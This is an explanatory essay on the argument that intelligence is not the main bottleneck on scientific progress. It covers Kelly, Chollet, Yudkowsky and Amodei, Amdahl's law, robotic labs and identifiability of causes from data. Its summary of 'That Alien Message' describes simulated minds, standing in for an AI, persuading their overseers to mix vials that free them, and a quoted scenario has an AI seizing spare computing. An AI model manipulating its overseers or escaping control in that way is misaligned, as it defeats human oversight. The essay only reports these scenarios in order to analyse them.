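# The argument that intelligence is not the bottleneck on scientific progress

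## What the argument says and which versions of it people hold

The bottleneck argument is that something other than intelligence mainly limits scientific progress. Sceptics who make it point to experiments that take years, measurements nobody has made, instruments nobody has built, and the money and permissions that research needs. They use it against the prediction that artificial intelligence (AI) more intelligent than people would solve most of the open problems of science within years, or on the boldest accounts within days. Proponents usually base that prediction on an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI systems, each round faster or larger than the last.

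The idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote it down in 1965. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. He reasoned that designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines", and human intelligence would fall far behind. He called this an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

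Good's loop can start only if designing machines is an intellectual activity, and the machine can be the last invention anyone needs only if all other inventing is one too. A sceptic can accept Good's definition and still dispute both assumptions, because a designer also has to build the thing and find out whether it works.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, linked greater-than-human intelligence to faster science more explicitly. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that progress will be "much more rapid" once such intelligence drives it, and he expected developments once thought to be a million years away to arrive within a century. He argued by analogy. Animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection, which tests changes in the real world. Humans can run what-ifs in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge reasoned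 that machines running what-ifs at much higher speeds should open up a similar gap over humans.

That analogy holds only to the extent that the imagined outcomes are accurate. A person can predict the result of falling from a cliff without trying it, because people have watched things fall. They can predict what an untested drug does to the liver only if existing knowledge about livers already contains the answer, and sceptics and proponents disagree about how often it does.

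Many researchers have taken the prediction seriously. In the Lifeboat Foundation's repost of *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, François Chollet, the engineer who created the Keras deep-learning library, cites a 2015 email survey of AI researchers in which 29% of respondents called an intelligence explosion likely or highly likely and another 21% considered it a serious possibility.

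### Three claims that go by one name

People who say that intelligence is not the bottleneck can mean quite different things by it.

1. The insufficiency claim: intelligence alone is not enough for discovery. However well a mind reasons, it also needs facts about the world, and somebody has to go and get them.
2. The small-gain claim: at today's margin, more intelligence would speed science only a little, because other inputs are the scarce ones.
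3. The flattening claim: limits that have nothing to do with thinking would stop an intelligence explosion, or flatten it into something gradual.

None of these claims entails the next. A chemist needs some reaction data, but she might need ten results or ten million. More intelligence might do little for science today and a great deal later, once somebody has supplied whatever is now scarce. The flattening claim could also be true without doing much to support the sceptics. If science sped up a hundredfold and then levelled off, a century's progress would still take only a year.

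Proponents of an intelligence explosion accept that intelligence alone is not sufficient. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has argued for the possibility of an intelligence explosion since the 1990s, answered Chollet line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He knew of no major technical voice in the field, himself included, who claimed that problem-solving can go on independently of the environment. He agreed that it is a mathematical truth that a general learner needs some experience to get from its broad starting assumptions to a specific problem. But he objected that proving some experience is necessary does not show that a large amount is, or that the need slows anything down much. An AI learning to control an octopus's body would need experience whether it took three days or three decades.

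At least one writer has held the kind of view the sceptics attack, though. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, quoted an essay in favour of the singularity (the usual name for the upheaval that an intelligence explosion would bring) whose author thought that humans could probably solve the hard problems too, if they had a few hundred years to think about them. That comes close to denying the insufficiency claim outright, but the better-known proponents now put their case differently.

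The live dispute is therefore over the small-gain and flattening claims. Stating the small-gain claim precisely requires a term from economics, the marginal return to intelligence, which is how much faster a task or field advances when the intelligence applied to it rises and everything else stays fixed. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed the term in October 2024 in *Machines of Loving Grace*, and the economics blog Marginal Revolution highlighted the passage in *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024). An air force needs both planes and pilots, and hiring more pilots does little if it has run out of planes. Economists call such inputs complements, because a large supply of one is worth little when the other is scarce. Amodei suggested asking the same question about intelligence. The small-gain claim is that the marginal return to intelligence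 is low across most of science as it now stands.

In that form, the claim is empirical, and it may well be true of cell biology and false of mathematics. Amodei's wording allows for this, since he asks how much being smarter helps "with this task, and on what timescale". The economist Benjamin Jones opened a paper on AI with that question. However, the definition holds everything else fixed, and proponents doubt it would stay fixed. For example, a clever enough air force with too few planes would presumably build more.

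The main proponents differ in which of these claims they defend. Kelly's 2008 essay in The Technium, *Thinkism*, gave that name to the belief that thinking alone can solve problems. He objected that experiments take calendar time, which passes at the same rate however fast anyone thinks. He still hoped that AI would speed discovery significantly, so he defends the flattening claim but at most part of the small-gain claim. Chollet defended both in 2017, arguing that human problem-solving lives mostly in culture and tools and that some other part of the system always becomes the bottleneck. Ruxandra Teslo, a genomicist by training who co-founded the Clinical Trial Abundance project, wrote in 2026 that the main barriers to progress are "rarely a lack of intelligence". Her evidence in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* concerns medicine and does not address the intelligence explosion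 itself.

Amodei is harder to place because he expects very fast progress, especially in biology, but also thinks returns to intelligence diminish. He therefore expects AI to help build better AI, but by less than many people imagine. Yudkowsky and MIRI reject both the small-gain and the flattening claims. Yudkowsky accepts that there is a ceiling, since even the smartest mind cannot expand faster than light and will run out of atoms, but he thinks it is too high to offer any reassurance. The flattening claim therefore cannot be tested until sceptics say how high they think the ceiling is, which they seldom do.

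Two other objections sound much like the bottleneck argument but rest on different grounds. Chollet himself moved towards one of them in March 2026, in posts that the economist Noah Smith quotes in his newsletter Noahpinion. Chollet calls intelligence a conversion ratio with an upper bound and compares raising it to making a ball rounder, where further work eventually makes little difference. On that view, superhuman machines would add little because intelligence has little room left to increase. The bottleneck argument, by contrast, predicts modest gains however much intelligence increases. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Smith also quotes, predict that AI will not meaningfully beat trained people at forecasting events such as elections. If a machine did so, that would count heavily against a ceiling on intelligence but would not affect the argument that slow experiments limit progress.

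The other objection is that present AI is too weak. In *F Cancer*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, agrees with much of an essay by the physician Emilia Javorsky on why algorithms alone will not cure cancer, and mentions patents, incentives and drug prices. But he thinks she underrates how much the right algorithm matters and how far off it is. Evidence from industry often doesn't show which diagnosis is right. Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, said that the company had roughly 50 AI firms work on its data on 10,000 drug compounds and that none produced a working drug, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Rawat's *Drugmaker CEOs Say AI Alone Can't Cure Diseases*. The systems may not have been good enough, or perhaps no system could have found a drug in those data.

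### Better, faster, or more of it

"More intelligence" is also ambiguous. It can mean better thinking, faster thinking, or more copies thinking in parallel, and different limits apply to each.

Vinge already separated speed from quality. He called a human-like mind running at a higher rate "weak superhumanity", and reserved "strong superhumanity" for a mind that does more than run fast. He imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of doggy living would produce any human insight. Amodei's "powerful AI" combines all the senses of intelligence. *The Adolescence of Technology* repeats the core of his definition, a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. The full definition adds that millions of copies could run at once, each at perhaps ten to a hundred times human speed.

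Faster thinking directly shortens only the time spent thinking. Better thinking can also shorten the rest of the work, because a better scientist picks the experiment that settles the question and learns more from its result. Extra copies of an AI help when a problem splits into pieces or there are many separate problems, but they help little with a chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the one before.

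How well copies of an AI system would work together is an open question. Yudkowsky's reply for MIRI mentions the game in which Garry Kasparov, then the best chess player in the world, beat thousands of players who coordinated their moves in an online forum, led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky concludes that people pool their thinking badly, probably because speech carries so little information, and that one slightly better mind can therefore outdo a crowd. This is a single game played by people, and identical AI systems that exchange their working notes might work together much better. If they worked together as badly as the forum did, the millions of copies in Amodei's definition would accomplish far less than their number suggests.

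Smith, by contrast, sees copying as the surest gain, because the birth rate limits the number of human minds while anyone with the money can build another data centre. On Noahpinion, he lists copying among the benefits that would remain even if Chollet were right and machines never thought much better than people do.

### What a bottleneck does to a speed-up

The arithmetic behind most versions of the argument is Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who was concerned with how much a machine gains when only part of its work gets faster. Let p be the share of the total time that the improved part originally took, and s the factor by which that part speeds up. Then

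speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The first term in the denominator, 1 − p, is the time taken by everything that did not improve, and it does not depend on s.

In the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares explain the point with a shopping trip, on the page *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* The trip takes three hours, two of them on horseback to and from the store. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the two hours to twelve minutes, so the trip takes 1.2 hours, which is 2.5 times faster. In the formula, p is 2/3 and s is 10. Even with a car of unlimited speed, the hour of picking things off the shelves would remain, so the trip could never be more than three times faster.

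Put thinking in the place of travel, and the law gives the following for a research project:

| Share of the time that is thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.9 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 91 times | 100 times |

Once thinking is very fast, the overall speedup depends almost entirely on p, which is hard to measure. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, the geneticist Ran Blekhman invokes Amdahl's law after listing what sets the pace of research in his experience: legal agreements between universities, approvals for access to protected genomic data, training, hiring, visas, and peer review. He writes that AI currently improves almost none of these. The list is persuasive, but it doesn't give a value for p, and some of the delays overlap. A laboratory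 that waits eight months for a data agreement usually does other work in the meantime.

Proponents have made their own guesses. In 2017 Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers whose brains ran a thousand times faster inside a virtual environment, with access to computers but no new experiments in physics or biology. He thought AI progress might then go 50 times faster, but he gave no derivation. By Amdahl's law, that would mean thinking takes up about 98% of the work. In the same passage he allowed that computers a thousand times faster might speed up progress by at most a factor of 5. If the true factor were near 5, waiting for computers would take up close to 80% of the work. The two shares add up to more than 100%, so they can't both be fixed shares of the same work. But Yudkowsky was not assuming fixed shares, because he expected the sped-up researchers to choose smaller experiments, which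 finish sooner and need less computing.

Proponents accept the law's formula but reject the assumption, made in its simple use, that p is fixed. The shopping example treats the hour at the shelves as fixed, but Yudkowsky and Soares hold that thinking can make some tests unnecessary, lead to quicker ones, or make it possible to run many rough ones in parallel where people would run a single careful one. As evidence, they contrast software with space probes. Programmers can try a change in minutes, so they try things constantly and fix what breaks. Engineers who build a probe get one launch, so they think for much longer beforehand, pack in as many experiments as they can, and fit general-purpose instruments that they can redirect from Earth to test new ideas.

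The example of space probes shows people rearranging their work around a slow step and gaining more knowledge from each launch as a result. Sceptics can use the same example. The engineers have planned ahead just as Yudkowsky and Soares recommend, but a probe still needs years to reach its planet, and planetary science does not improve by the week as software does.

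## Experiments that take calendar time

In 2008 Kevin Kelly put delays like the years a space probe spends in flight at the centre of the bottleneck argument. Writing in The Technium, he argued against a story in which a superhuman AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours, learns to design artificial proteins in a few hours more, and emails orders to a dozen laboratories. Two days later a courier delivers proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny machine, which then builds better ones. Kelly asked what would really happen the day after such an AI appeared, and his answer was "not much".

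### Kelly's argument, step by step

Kelly reaches that answer in four steps:

1. Finding out how something works takes a correct hypothesis, and a correct hypothesis takes the right data. Nobody could discover how cells age by reading every existing paper and contemplating them.
2. For the hard problems, most of the right data do not exist yet. Only experiments in the real world will produce them.
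3. Experiments on living things run at the speed of the organism. They take "years, or months, or at least days", and a cell's metabolism does not speed up to suit whoever is watching it.
4. Simulation doesn't remove the wait. Kelly expects people to simulate whole cells one day and to run the simulations very fast, but someone still has to check them against real cells.

So thinking faster does not bring the results faster. Kelly concedes that he sees nothing in physics or in the human mind that rules out a machine smarter than people, and he thinks one could well appear before 2045. He expects it to speed up science, as ordinary computers already have, and to ask questions that no human would ask.

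The prediction that not much happens the next day is true if a problem requires even one new experiment that takes more than a day. But it would also be true in a world where AI cured most diseases within a year. The story Kelly attacks also includes some waiting, since the proteins take two days to arrive, but it requires them to work the first time. The disagreement is about how many rounds of trial and error a problem needs.

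Kelly then makes a much stronger claim, that the singularity will be "constantly retreating" and will never arrive. If a problem needs n rounds of experiment, each of which depends on the result of the one before and takes time t, nobody can solve it in less than n × t, however fast they think. For the singularity to keep retreating, n × t would have to be many decades for most of the problems that people care about. Kelly supports this by saying that immortality will take "many generations of experiments on living organisms", but he gives no number. Immortality is also about the most favorable example he could have picked, because testing whether a treatment lengthens life can take as long as the life itself. He partly withdraws the claim in his last paragraph, where people look back and decide that the singularity did happen, but with slower and less expected benefits.

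Another of his essays, The Technium's *The Thinkism Fallacy*, adds imagination, perseverance and experience to the list of things that intelligence needs, and suggests that humans can supply them. These additions are weaker, because a machine that never tires has more perseverance than any scientist, and imagination may not be separate from intelligence. The need for data is a stronger argument, because no mind can produce data just by thinking.

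### Ways to shorten the wait

In *Think Twice* (2013), a blogger replied to Kelly that an AI could run experiments faster and more efficiently, run many at once, and choose better ones. Yudkowsky and Soares give a longer list in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. Every method on either list works by lowering n or t, and how well it works depends heavily on the field.

Good enough reasoning can sometimes replace an experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares mention AI systems that learn to pilot robots, in some cases purely in simulation, which works because people already know a lot about how bodies move. Chemists know less about which solids will form in a furnace. The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley that makes inorganic powders, started from compounds that computer calculations had predicted to be stable. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives a corrected count of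 36 compounds made out of 57 attempted, with four cases still inconclusive. Chemists could not have learned from the calculations alone which of the 57 they could make.

A researcher can also look for a quicker test that is nearly as good. Biologists who study ageing often use a roundworm because it lives about three weeks, while a mouse lives two or three years. In 1993 Cynthia Kenyon's laboratory reported that mutations in a single gene more than doubled the worm's lifespan, and later work found that related genes also affect lifespan in mice. But the gains in mice were much smaller, which biologists could learn only by following mice until they died.

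*Think Twice* tries to get round this by suggesting that nobody may need to understand ageing if doctors can repair the damage faster than it builds up. That could remove many rounds of research, but someone would still have to find out whether the repaired animals live longer. The post also suggests that superintelligent machines would be as far beyond us and our timescales as we are beyond squirrels, which cannot comprehend human projects. But a biologist studying how squirrels age still has to wait for them to grow old, despite being far more intelligent than they are.

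Running many rough tests in parallel already works very well. *Think Twice* describes a screening machine that carried out 1,536 chemical experiments at once, using 23 billionths of a litre of each compound. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, *Scientific American*, 2026) reports that the drug company Recursion runs 2.2 million experiments a week. Repetition averages out random errors, but it doesn't remove an error that every test shares.

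The biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks and OpenAI ran into a shared error of this kind when they tried to make proteins more cheaply without living cells. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how GPT-5 designed chemical mixtures and robots tested them in plastic plates with 384 wells. The team then retested the most promising mixtures in small tubes. Among the six mixtures they list, the one with the highest yield in the plates came fifth in the tubes, and the one with the lowest yield in the plates tied for first. The plate readings were noisy, so the ranking is uncertain. But yields were generally lower in the plates, probably because the liquid got less oxygen there, and testing another thousand plates would not have fixed that.

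The same project combined many tests in one, another item on the supplement's list, by varying more than a dozen ingredients at once. In the last round, mixtures that contained a cheap chemical called spermidine had a median yield of 0.253 grams per litre, against 0.131 for those without it. The two groups may have differed in other ingredients too, so the gap does not measure the effect of spermidine alone. Smith and colleagues call this and similar findings plausible but in need of further experiments. Combining the tests saved rounds at the start, but these follow-up experiments remained to be done.

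Better equipment can shorten each round of experiments, but not below the time the process itself takes. Asharq Al-Awsat's *When the Laboratory Chooses Its Next Experiment* describes PoLARIS, a system from North Carolina State University and Brown University that makes light-emitting materials in tiny flowing droplets. It ran 120 experiments in 12 hours, or one every six minutes, and used each result to adjust the next recipe. The A-Lab's newer line for air-sensitive materials is much slower. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) reports that its robots need about 76 minutes to weigh, mix, grind and prepare each sample, and that heating then takes 21 hours on average. If the robots worked instantly, the cycle would fall from a little over 22 hours to 21. Two furnaces hold six samples each, so a cycle gives twelve results, but none of the twelve recipes can be adjusted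 using the other results.

A hundred rounds of experiments, run one after another, would take PoLARIS ten hours and the A-Lab's furnaces about three months. If each round had to follow mice through their whole lives, a hundred rounds would take two or three centuries.

Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest building something that will work whichever way the answer turns out. They cite the Global Positioning System, whose engineers prepared for Einstein's theory to be right and for it to be wrong. The 1977 test satellite carried a correction for relativity that they could switch on from the ground. This was easy to do because there were only two possibilities, both known. Flu vaccines hedge in the same way across three or four strains, which experts choose months in advance. In the 2014–15 season the main strain changed after the experts chose, and the vaccine gave poor protection.

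An experiment is hard to speed up when each step depends on the previous one. Richard Lenski's laboratory has grown twelve populations of *E. coli* bacteria since 1988. After about 31,000 generations, or fifteen years, cells in one population gained the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen. The team later restarted evolution from frozen ancestors of that population, and the ability reappeared mainly from the later ones, which suggests that another mutation had to come first. Growing more populations would have given evolution more chances, but each would still have had to acquire its mutations in order. A fair objection is that a scientist who knew the right mutations could edit them in directly, but in this case people learned about them from the fifteen-year run.

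### The examples proponents give

Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Human Genome Project as an example of intelligent people noticing bottlenecks and removing them. Planners expected it to take fifteen years and $3 billion, and it finished two years early and $300 million under budget. These figures are right, but taking thirteen years instead of fifteen is a speed-up of only about 1.15 times. The sequencing centres produced most of the sequence in 1999 and 2000 and spent the remaining years closing gaps and correcting errors, so the supplement is wrong to say that most of the mapping happened in the last two years.

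Several things sped up the work. New sequencing machines, which read DNA in thin glass capillaries, reached the market in the late 1990s and needed much less hand labour than the old ones. In 1998 the biologist Craig Venter started a private company, Celera, to sequence the genome first, and the public project brought its deadlines forward. Its funders, including Britain's Wellcome Trust, put in more money. A lot of good thinking went into the machines and the sequencing strategies, so intelligence can be credited with some of the speedup. But this history doesn't show how much a smarter team would have gained with the old machines and budget.

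The genome also suits parallel work unusually well, because laboratories can cut it into pieces and read them separately. This approach failed for about 8% of the genome, mostly long repetitive stretches, because the machines read pieces too short to tell one repeat from another. The 2003 sequence left those parts out, and scientists finished them only in 2022, using machines that read much longer pieces.

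The supplement's space engineers, who get only one launch, are a good example of thinking in place of testing. Their planning works largely because they can calculate a path to Jupiter from laws that people have checked for centuries, and can reproduce cold and vacuum in chambers on the ground. They do worse when a mission depends on something nobody has measured. NASA's InSight lander reached Mars in 2018 with a probe designed to hammer itself up to five metres into the ground, but the soil clumped and gave too little friction, and the probe barely got below the surface. The team spent almost two years trying to help it along with the lander's robotic arm, the kind of flexible, remote-controlled equipment that Yudkowsky and Soares recommend, but gave up in January 2021.

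*Think Twice* also points to the Second World War. It claims that radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers all appeared within six years, and offers a guess that innovation ran three to four times faster than in a similar period before. Radar and jet aircraft came slightly earlier, since Britain had a working chain of radar stations before the war and a German jet flew a few days before the invasion of Poland. The post attributes the speed-up to more money, more scientists, harder work and closer contact between scientists, and argues that an AI could arrange all of these for itself. This argument is reasonable for an AI with a wartime budget, but weak for one that has only its intelligence.

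### What automated laboratories have done

Robotic laboratories speed up the work people do by hand but not the physical processes in the materials, so they are a fairly direct test of this dispute. Sisson reports that the A-Lab now runs experiments roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher, but doesn't explain how anyone measured this. The lab's furnaces are no faster than anyone else's, so most of the speedup presumably comes from running many samples day and night. At Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a robot called Big Kahuna lets battery researchers do 5 to 10 times more experiments than they could by hand, according to AZoM's *Open Source AutoLabs Tool Speeds Battery Science Innovation at PNNL*. But it can take a scientist and an engineer weeks to translate a single experiment into the robot's instructions.

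PNNL built an AI system, AutoLabs, to do that translation. R&D World's *PNNL's self-correcting AI AutoLabs still needs an expert in the loop* reports that the physical robot fully carried out two of five test experiments of increasing difficulty. The tests used one instrument in one laboratory, and the researchers called the work a case study.

The A-Lab has a longer record, and people do more of the work there than the word "autonomous" suggests. When a rack jams or a sample spills at night, the robots often cannot reset themselves, so a graduate student is alerted and tries to fix the fault from bed. Staff also clean and restock the equipment by hand. *AI for Science in Space* (2026) reports that after the original run, staff reground some failed samples, heated them to higher temperatures and obtained two more of the target compounds. Human experts still make the final identification of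 the robots' products, according to the methods section of *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (2026).

That last task has caused the most trouble. The A-Lab originally claimed to have made 41 new compounds in 58 attempts over 17 days, according to Chemistry World. Outside chemists doubted that the materials were new and that the data supported the claims, and *Nature* later published a correction. *AEGIS* (2026), a paper about detecting errors in robotic experiments, still gives the old figure. It also describes a worse kind of failure, in which a robot's run goes wrong without any error message and the bad data feed into the next round of experiments. A person at a bench might notice an empty well, but nobody can check hundreds of thousands of wells.

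The Ginkgo and OpenAI project best shows where the time goes. Over six months, the robots tested about 36,000 mixtures, and the best one made a standard test protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 in the best earlier report. Michael Jewett, whose Stanford laboratory had set that earlier mark, called the result "a pretty big deal" in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. The project ran six rounds, and most reactions incubated for about 20 hours. If all the plates in a round had incubated together, the waiting that Kelly describes would have taken about five days of the six months.

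Much of the rest was ordinary laboratory work. In the first round, repeats of the same mixture varied by more than 40%, so Ginkgo's staff reformulated some of the chemical stocks. They bought reagents that GPT-5 had requested, though suppliers did not sell most of the requested enzymes. They also improved the cell extract, changed the DNA template, and wrote all of the robots' protocols. GPT-5's errors were rare, with serious flaws in two of 480 plates. In one of those, it got a unit conversion wrong, so the wells contained only two sugars.

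That breakdown is a problem for both sides. The biology was not the slow part, so Kelly's point about metabolism explains little of the six months, and an organisation with better planning could have shortened them considerably. But it is hard to see how a smarter model would have made the reagents arrive sooner. It is also unclear how much the model contributed, because the biggest jump in performance came in the third round after the initial one, when the team had just improved the extract and the DNA and had also given GPT-5 internet access and a copy of the rival laboratory's paper. The winning recipes may not suit many other proteins, since a mixture that worked well for the test protein made only six of twelve others in amounts visible on a standard gel.

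OpenAI's announcement *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) states that in much of life science "the bottleneck is iteration". Milad Abolhasani of North Carolina State University, who also builds AI systems for research, discusses algorithms that propose materials faster than laboratories can test them in an August 2026 *Science* article, summarised by Asharq Al-Awsat. Yet *Heuristics for lab robotics and where its future may go*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes the remark that anyone who visits a few biology laboratories will see robots standing idle.

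Andrew Beam, chief technology officer of Lila Sciences, a start-up that builds AI for scientific reasoning, disagrees with OpenAI's diagnosis. He told Sisson that most discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize are "intelligence-limited", because most biology prizes went to people who connected areas that others had kept apart. Beam has a commercial interest in this claim, and he offers no count of the prizes. If he is right, those discoveries depended on combining results that other people had already published, and faster experiments would not have brought them sooner.

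## What can be worked out from data already collected

If Beam is right, a better reasoner could probably still make discoveries from the published record without a new experiment. How many depends on how much the existing data can settle. Probability theory limits this, and at first sight the limit seems to support the proponents.

### How little evidence a perfect reasoner needs

If exactly one of N equally likely hypotheses is true, identifying it takes at least log₂ N bits of relevant evidence. This is because the answer to a yes-or-no question carries at most one bit, and a bit can rule out on average no more than half of the remaining hypotheses. A million hypotheses require about 20 bits, and a billion require about 30. If the hypotheses are not equally likely, one that starts with a probability of 1 in 2ᵏ needs about k bits to reach even odds.

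Scientists have far more data than that. One uncompressed webcam frame, 640 by 480 pixels at 24 bits each, holds more than seven million bits. If every bit helped to distinguish between hypotheses, a single frame would be enough to pick one out of a set so large that writing its size takes more than two million digits.

Yudkowsky gives the same bound in his 2008 short story *That Alien Message*, with two conditions. A repetitive message conveys no more than its compressed version would, and a bit conveys nothing about a quantity it isn't correlated with. Both conditions matter a lot in practice. The next frame from the webcam mostly repeats the last one, so it adds far fewer than seven million bits. A lack of correlation is harder to notice, because data can be plentiful, precise and about the right subject, and still not help answer the question.

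### Two explanations that old data cannot separate

Identifiability is the question of whether the available data could, even in principle, distinguish between the competing hypotheses. In an invented example, researchers have recorded whether each of a very large number of people has a high level of some protein in the blood (X = 1) and whether each has a certain disease (Y = 1). They are considering two models.

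- Model A: a hidden gene variant, Z, which half the population carries, influences both. X matches Z 90% of the time, and so, independently, does Y. The protein does nothing to cause the disease.
- Model B: half the population has a high protein level, and the protein itself acts on the disease, so that Y matches X 82% of the time.

Under model A, X and Y agree when both match Z or when both fail to. That happens with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, the same as under model B. Both models therefore predict exactly the same proportions in the records:

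| | Disease (Y = 1) | No disease (Y = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| High protein (X = 1) | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| Low protein (X = 0) | 0.09 | 0.41 |

By Bayes' rule, the odds between two hypotheses after seeing some data equal the odds before, multiplied by the ratio of the data's probabilities under the two hypotheses. Here the ratio is 1 for every record, so even a billion records leave the odds unchanged. A superintelligence would do no better with them than a student, and it might do worse if it preferred model B for having no hidden variable and model A were true.

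An experiment can distinguish model A from model B. Suppose a drug sets X to 1 in everyone who takes it. Under model A the drug doesn't affect the gene, so the chance of disease is 0.5. Under model B it is 0.82. Each treated person provides about a third of a bit of evidence on average, so results from twenty people would typically favour the true model by about a hundred to one. But those who fall ill might take years to do so, which is Kelly's point about calendar time.

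Drug companies have had this problem with HDL, or "good" cholesterol. Decades of records showed that people with more HDL had fewer heart attacks, and several companies developed drugs to raise it. In 2012, a trial of one of them, dalcetrapib, in nearly 16,000 patients found that it raised HDL by about a third but did not reduce heart attacks. The truth was closer to model A, although the records had looked like model B.

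Part of the HDL story helps the proponents. Also in 2012, a team of geneticists compared people who inherit a variant that raises HDL with people who don't, and found no difference in heart attacks. Which variant a child gets from a parent is close to random, so the comparison resembles a randomized trial. In terms of the example, the variant is a third quantity that changes X and affects Y in no other way. A clever enough reasoner might have looked for it before the companies paid for their trials. Even a very intelligent reasoner cannot get an answer out of data that do not bear on the question, but can sometimes notice that other data do. The comparison still required genetic data from tens of thousands of people, which had become affordable to collect only a few years earlier.

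### The falling apple

*That Alien Message* is the best-known argument that people learn far less from their data than they could. The story is set in a world where the average IQ is 140. One night, stars start to brighten or dim by a factor of exactly 256, timed so that one change reaches Earth each second. People read the changes as bits, which stop after 4,194,304 and turn out to form a grid. After years of analysis, two theories remain. The grid is either a picture of objects in a five-dimensional world or the output of a cellular automaton, a simple program that updates cells by fixed rules.

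Ten years later a second grid arrives, which fits the five-dimensional theory but not the other one. The third grid contains information about acceleration and forces a major revision, and by the fifth the predictions are correct. Much later, the humans discover that the senders are not very intelligent and are simulating our universe on a computer. The humans learn the senders' science and persuade one of them to mix the contents of some vials, from which tiny machines assemble themselves. The escape takes three of the aliens' days, or half a billion human years. The humans stand for an AI and the aliens for us.

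Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using his observations efficiently. He also makes the much-quoted claim that a Bayesian superintelligence (one that updates its beliefs exactly as probability theory requires) watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as "the dominant hypothesis".

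The story is less extreme than that claim. Even in a world full of Einsteins, one grid leaves two theories tied for a decade, until a new grid breaks the tie. At the end, the humans read the aliens' physics papers and still have to get someone to mix the vials. The physics of the alien world also shows up in the grids because the author put it there.

In 2023 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long reply with several arguments against the claim about the apple. He takes the claim to mean that a superintelligence would rank Newton's law of gravity among its top hypotheses after three frames, and would give general relativity a decent probability after one frame of an apple and one of a blade of grass.

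- The information runs out quickly. The first frames reveal a great deal, perhaps including that objects exist and that space has three dimensions. By the twentieth frame of steady acceleration, there is little left to learn.
- Newton's law says that masses attract each other, but two falling apples show no sign of attraction. titotal puts the force between two apples half a metre apart at about two trillionths of a newton, while a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with billions of times more. His figure for the resulting acceleration is about ten times too small, but this doesn't rescue the webcam. In ten seconds each apple would move about a billionth of a metre, perhaps a millionth of what one pixel covers.
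- Other explanations look simpler. The camera could be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground could pull on everything equally. Newton's explanation requires an object off-screen that is some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in view.
- The pictures may not show a real world at all. titotal's own apple and grass were computer graphics, and neither program contained general relativity.

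The argument about apples can be put in terms of identifiability. At the Earth's surface, general relativity corrects Newton's predictions by about one part in a billion. A webcam cannot detect a difference that small, so the two theories predict the same frames, and the frames don't change the odds between them. A reasoner could still favour general relativity as the more elegant theory, but the video would not be the reason.

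titotal admits that his reading is not the only one. Yudkowsky says that general relativity would be a hypothesis under consideration, which is a weaker claim, and for a mind with enormous computing power it may well be true. The theory takes little space to write down, and such a mind could hold a very long list. The trouble is that being on the list isn't worth much, since nobody can design anything with a theory that is one of millions still in play.

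A better reply to titotal is that he looks mainly for evidence of gravity. A photograph of a wet apple also contains colours, highlights and the bending of light in drops of water, and physicists reached relativity by studying light. It is unclear how much of that a real camera would capture. Titotal does accept that an AI with all the same information as physicists could work out the laws "way, way faster" than they did, but he thinks it would still need the experiments.

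### What Einstein had to go on

Yudkowsky's real-life example is Einstein. In *Einstein's Speed*, also from 2008, he argues that Einstein had almost no data for general relativity apart from the orbit of Mercury, and used that only at the end, as a check. Einstein relied instead on the character of the laws already known. Nobody in a closed room can tell how fast the room is moving, and Einstein thought that nobody should be able to tell acceleration from gravity either. He then looked for the simplest law with that property. Yudkowsky counts this as learning from data, but from data that everyone else already had. He imagines other Earths whose physicists patch Newton's law with one correction after another, and later insist that no mind could have found general relativity with fewer experiments.

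Much of what Einstein needed for general relativity already existed. He started in 1907 from the equivalence principle, which holds that the effects of gravity and acceleration are locally the same. The principle rests on the fact that all objects fall at the same rate, which Newton had checked with pendulums to about one part in a thousand. By 1890 the physicist Loránd Eötvös had checked it to about one part in twenty million. Einstein later recalled that he had not doubted the principle, even though he did not know of Eötvös's work at first. In 1912 his friend, the mathematician Marcel Grossmann, led him to the geometry of curved spaces that Bernhard Riemann had begun in the 1850s.

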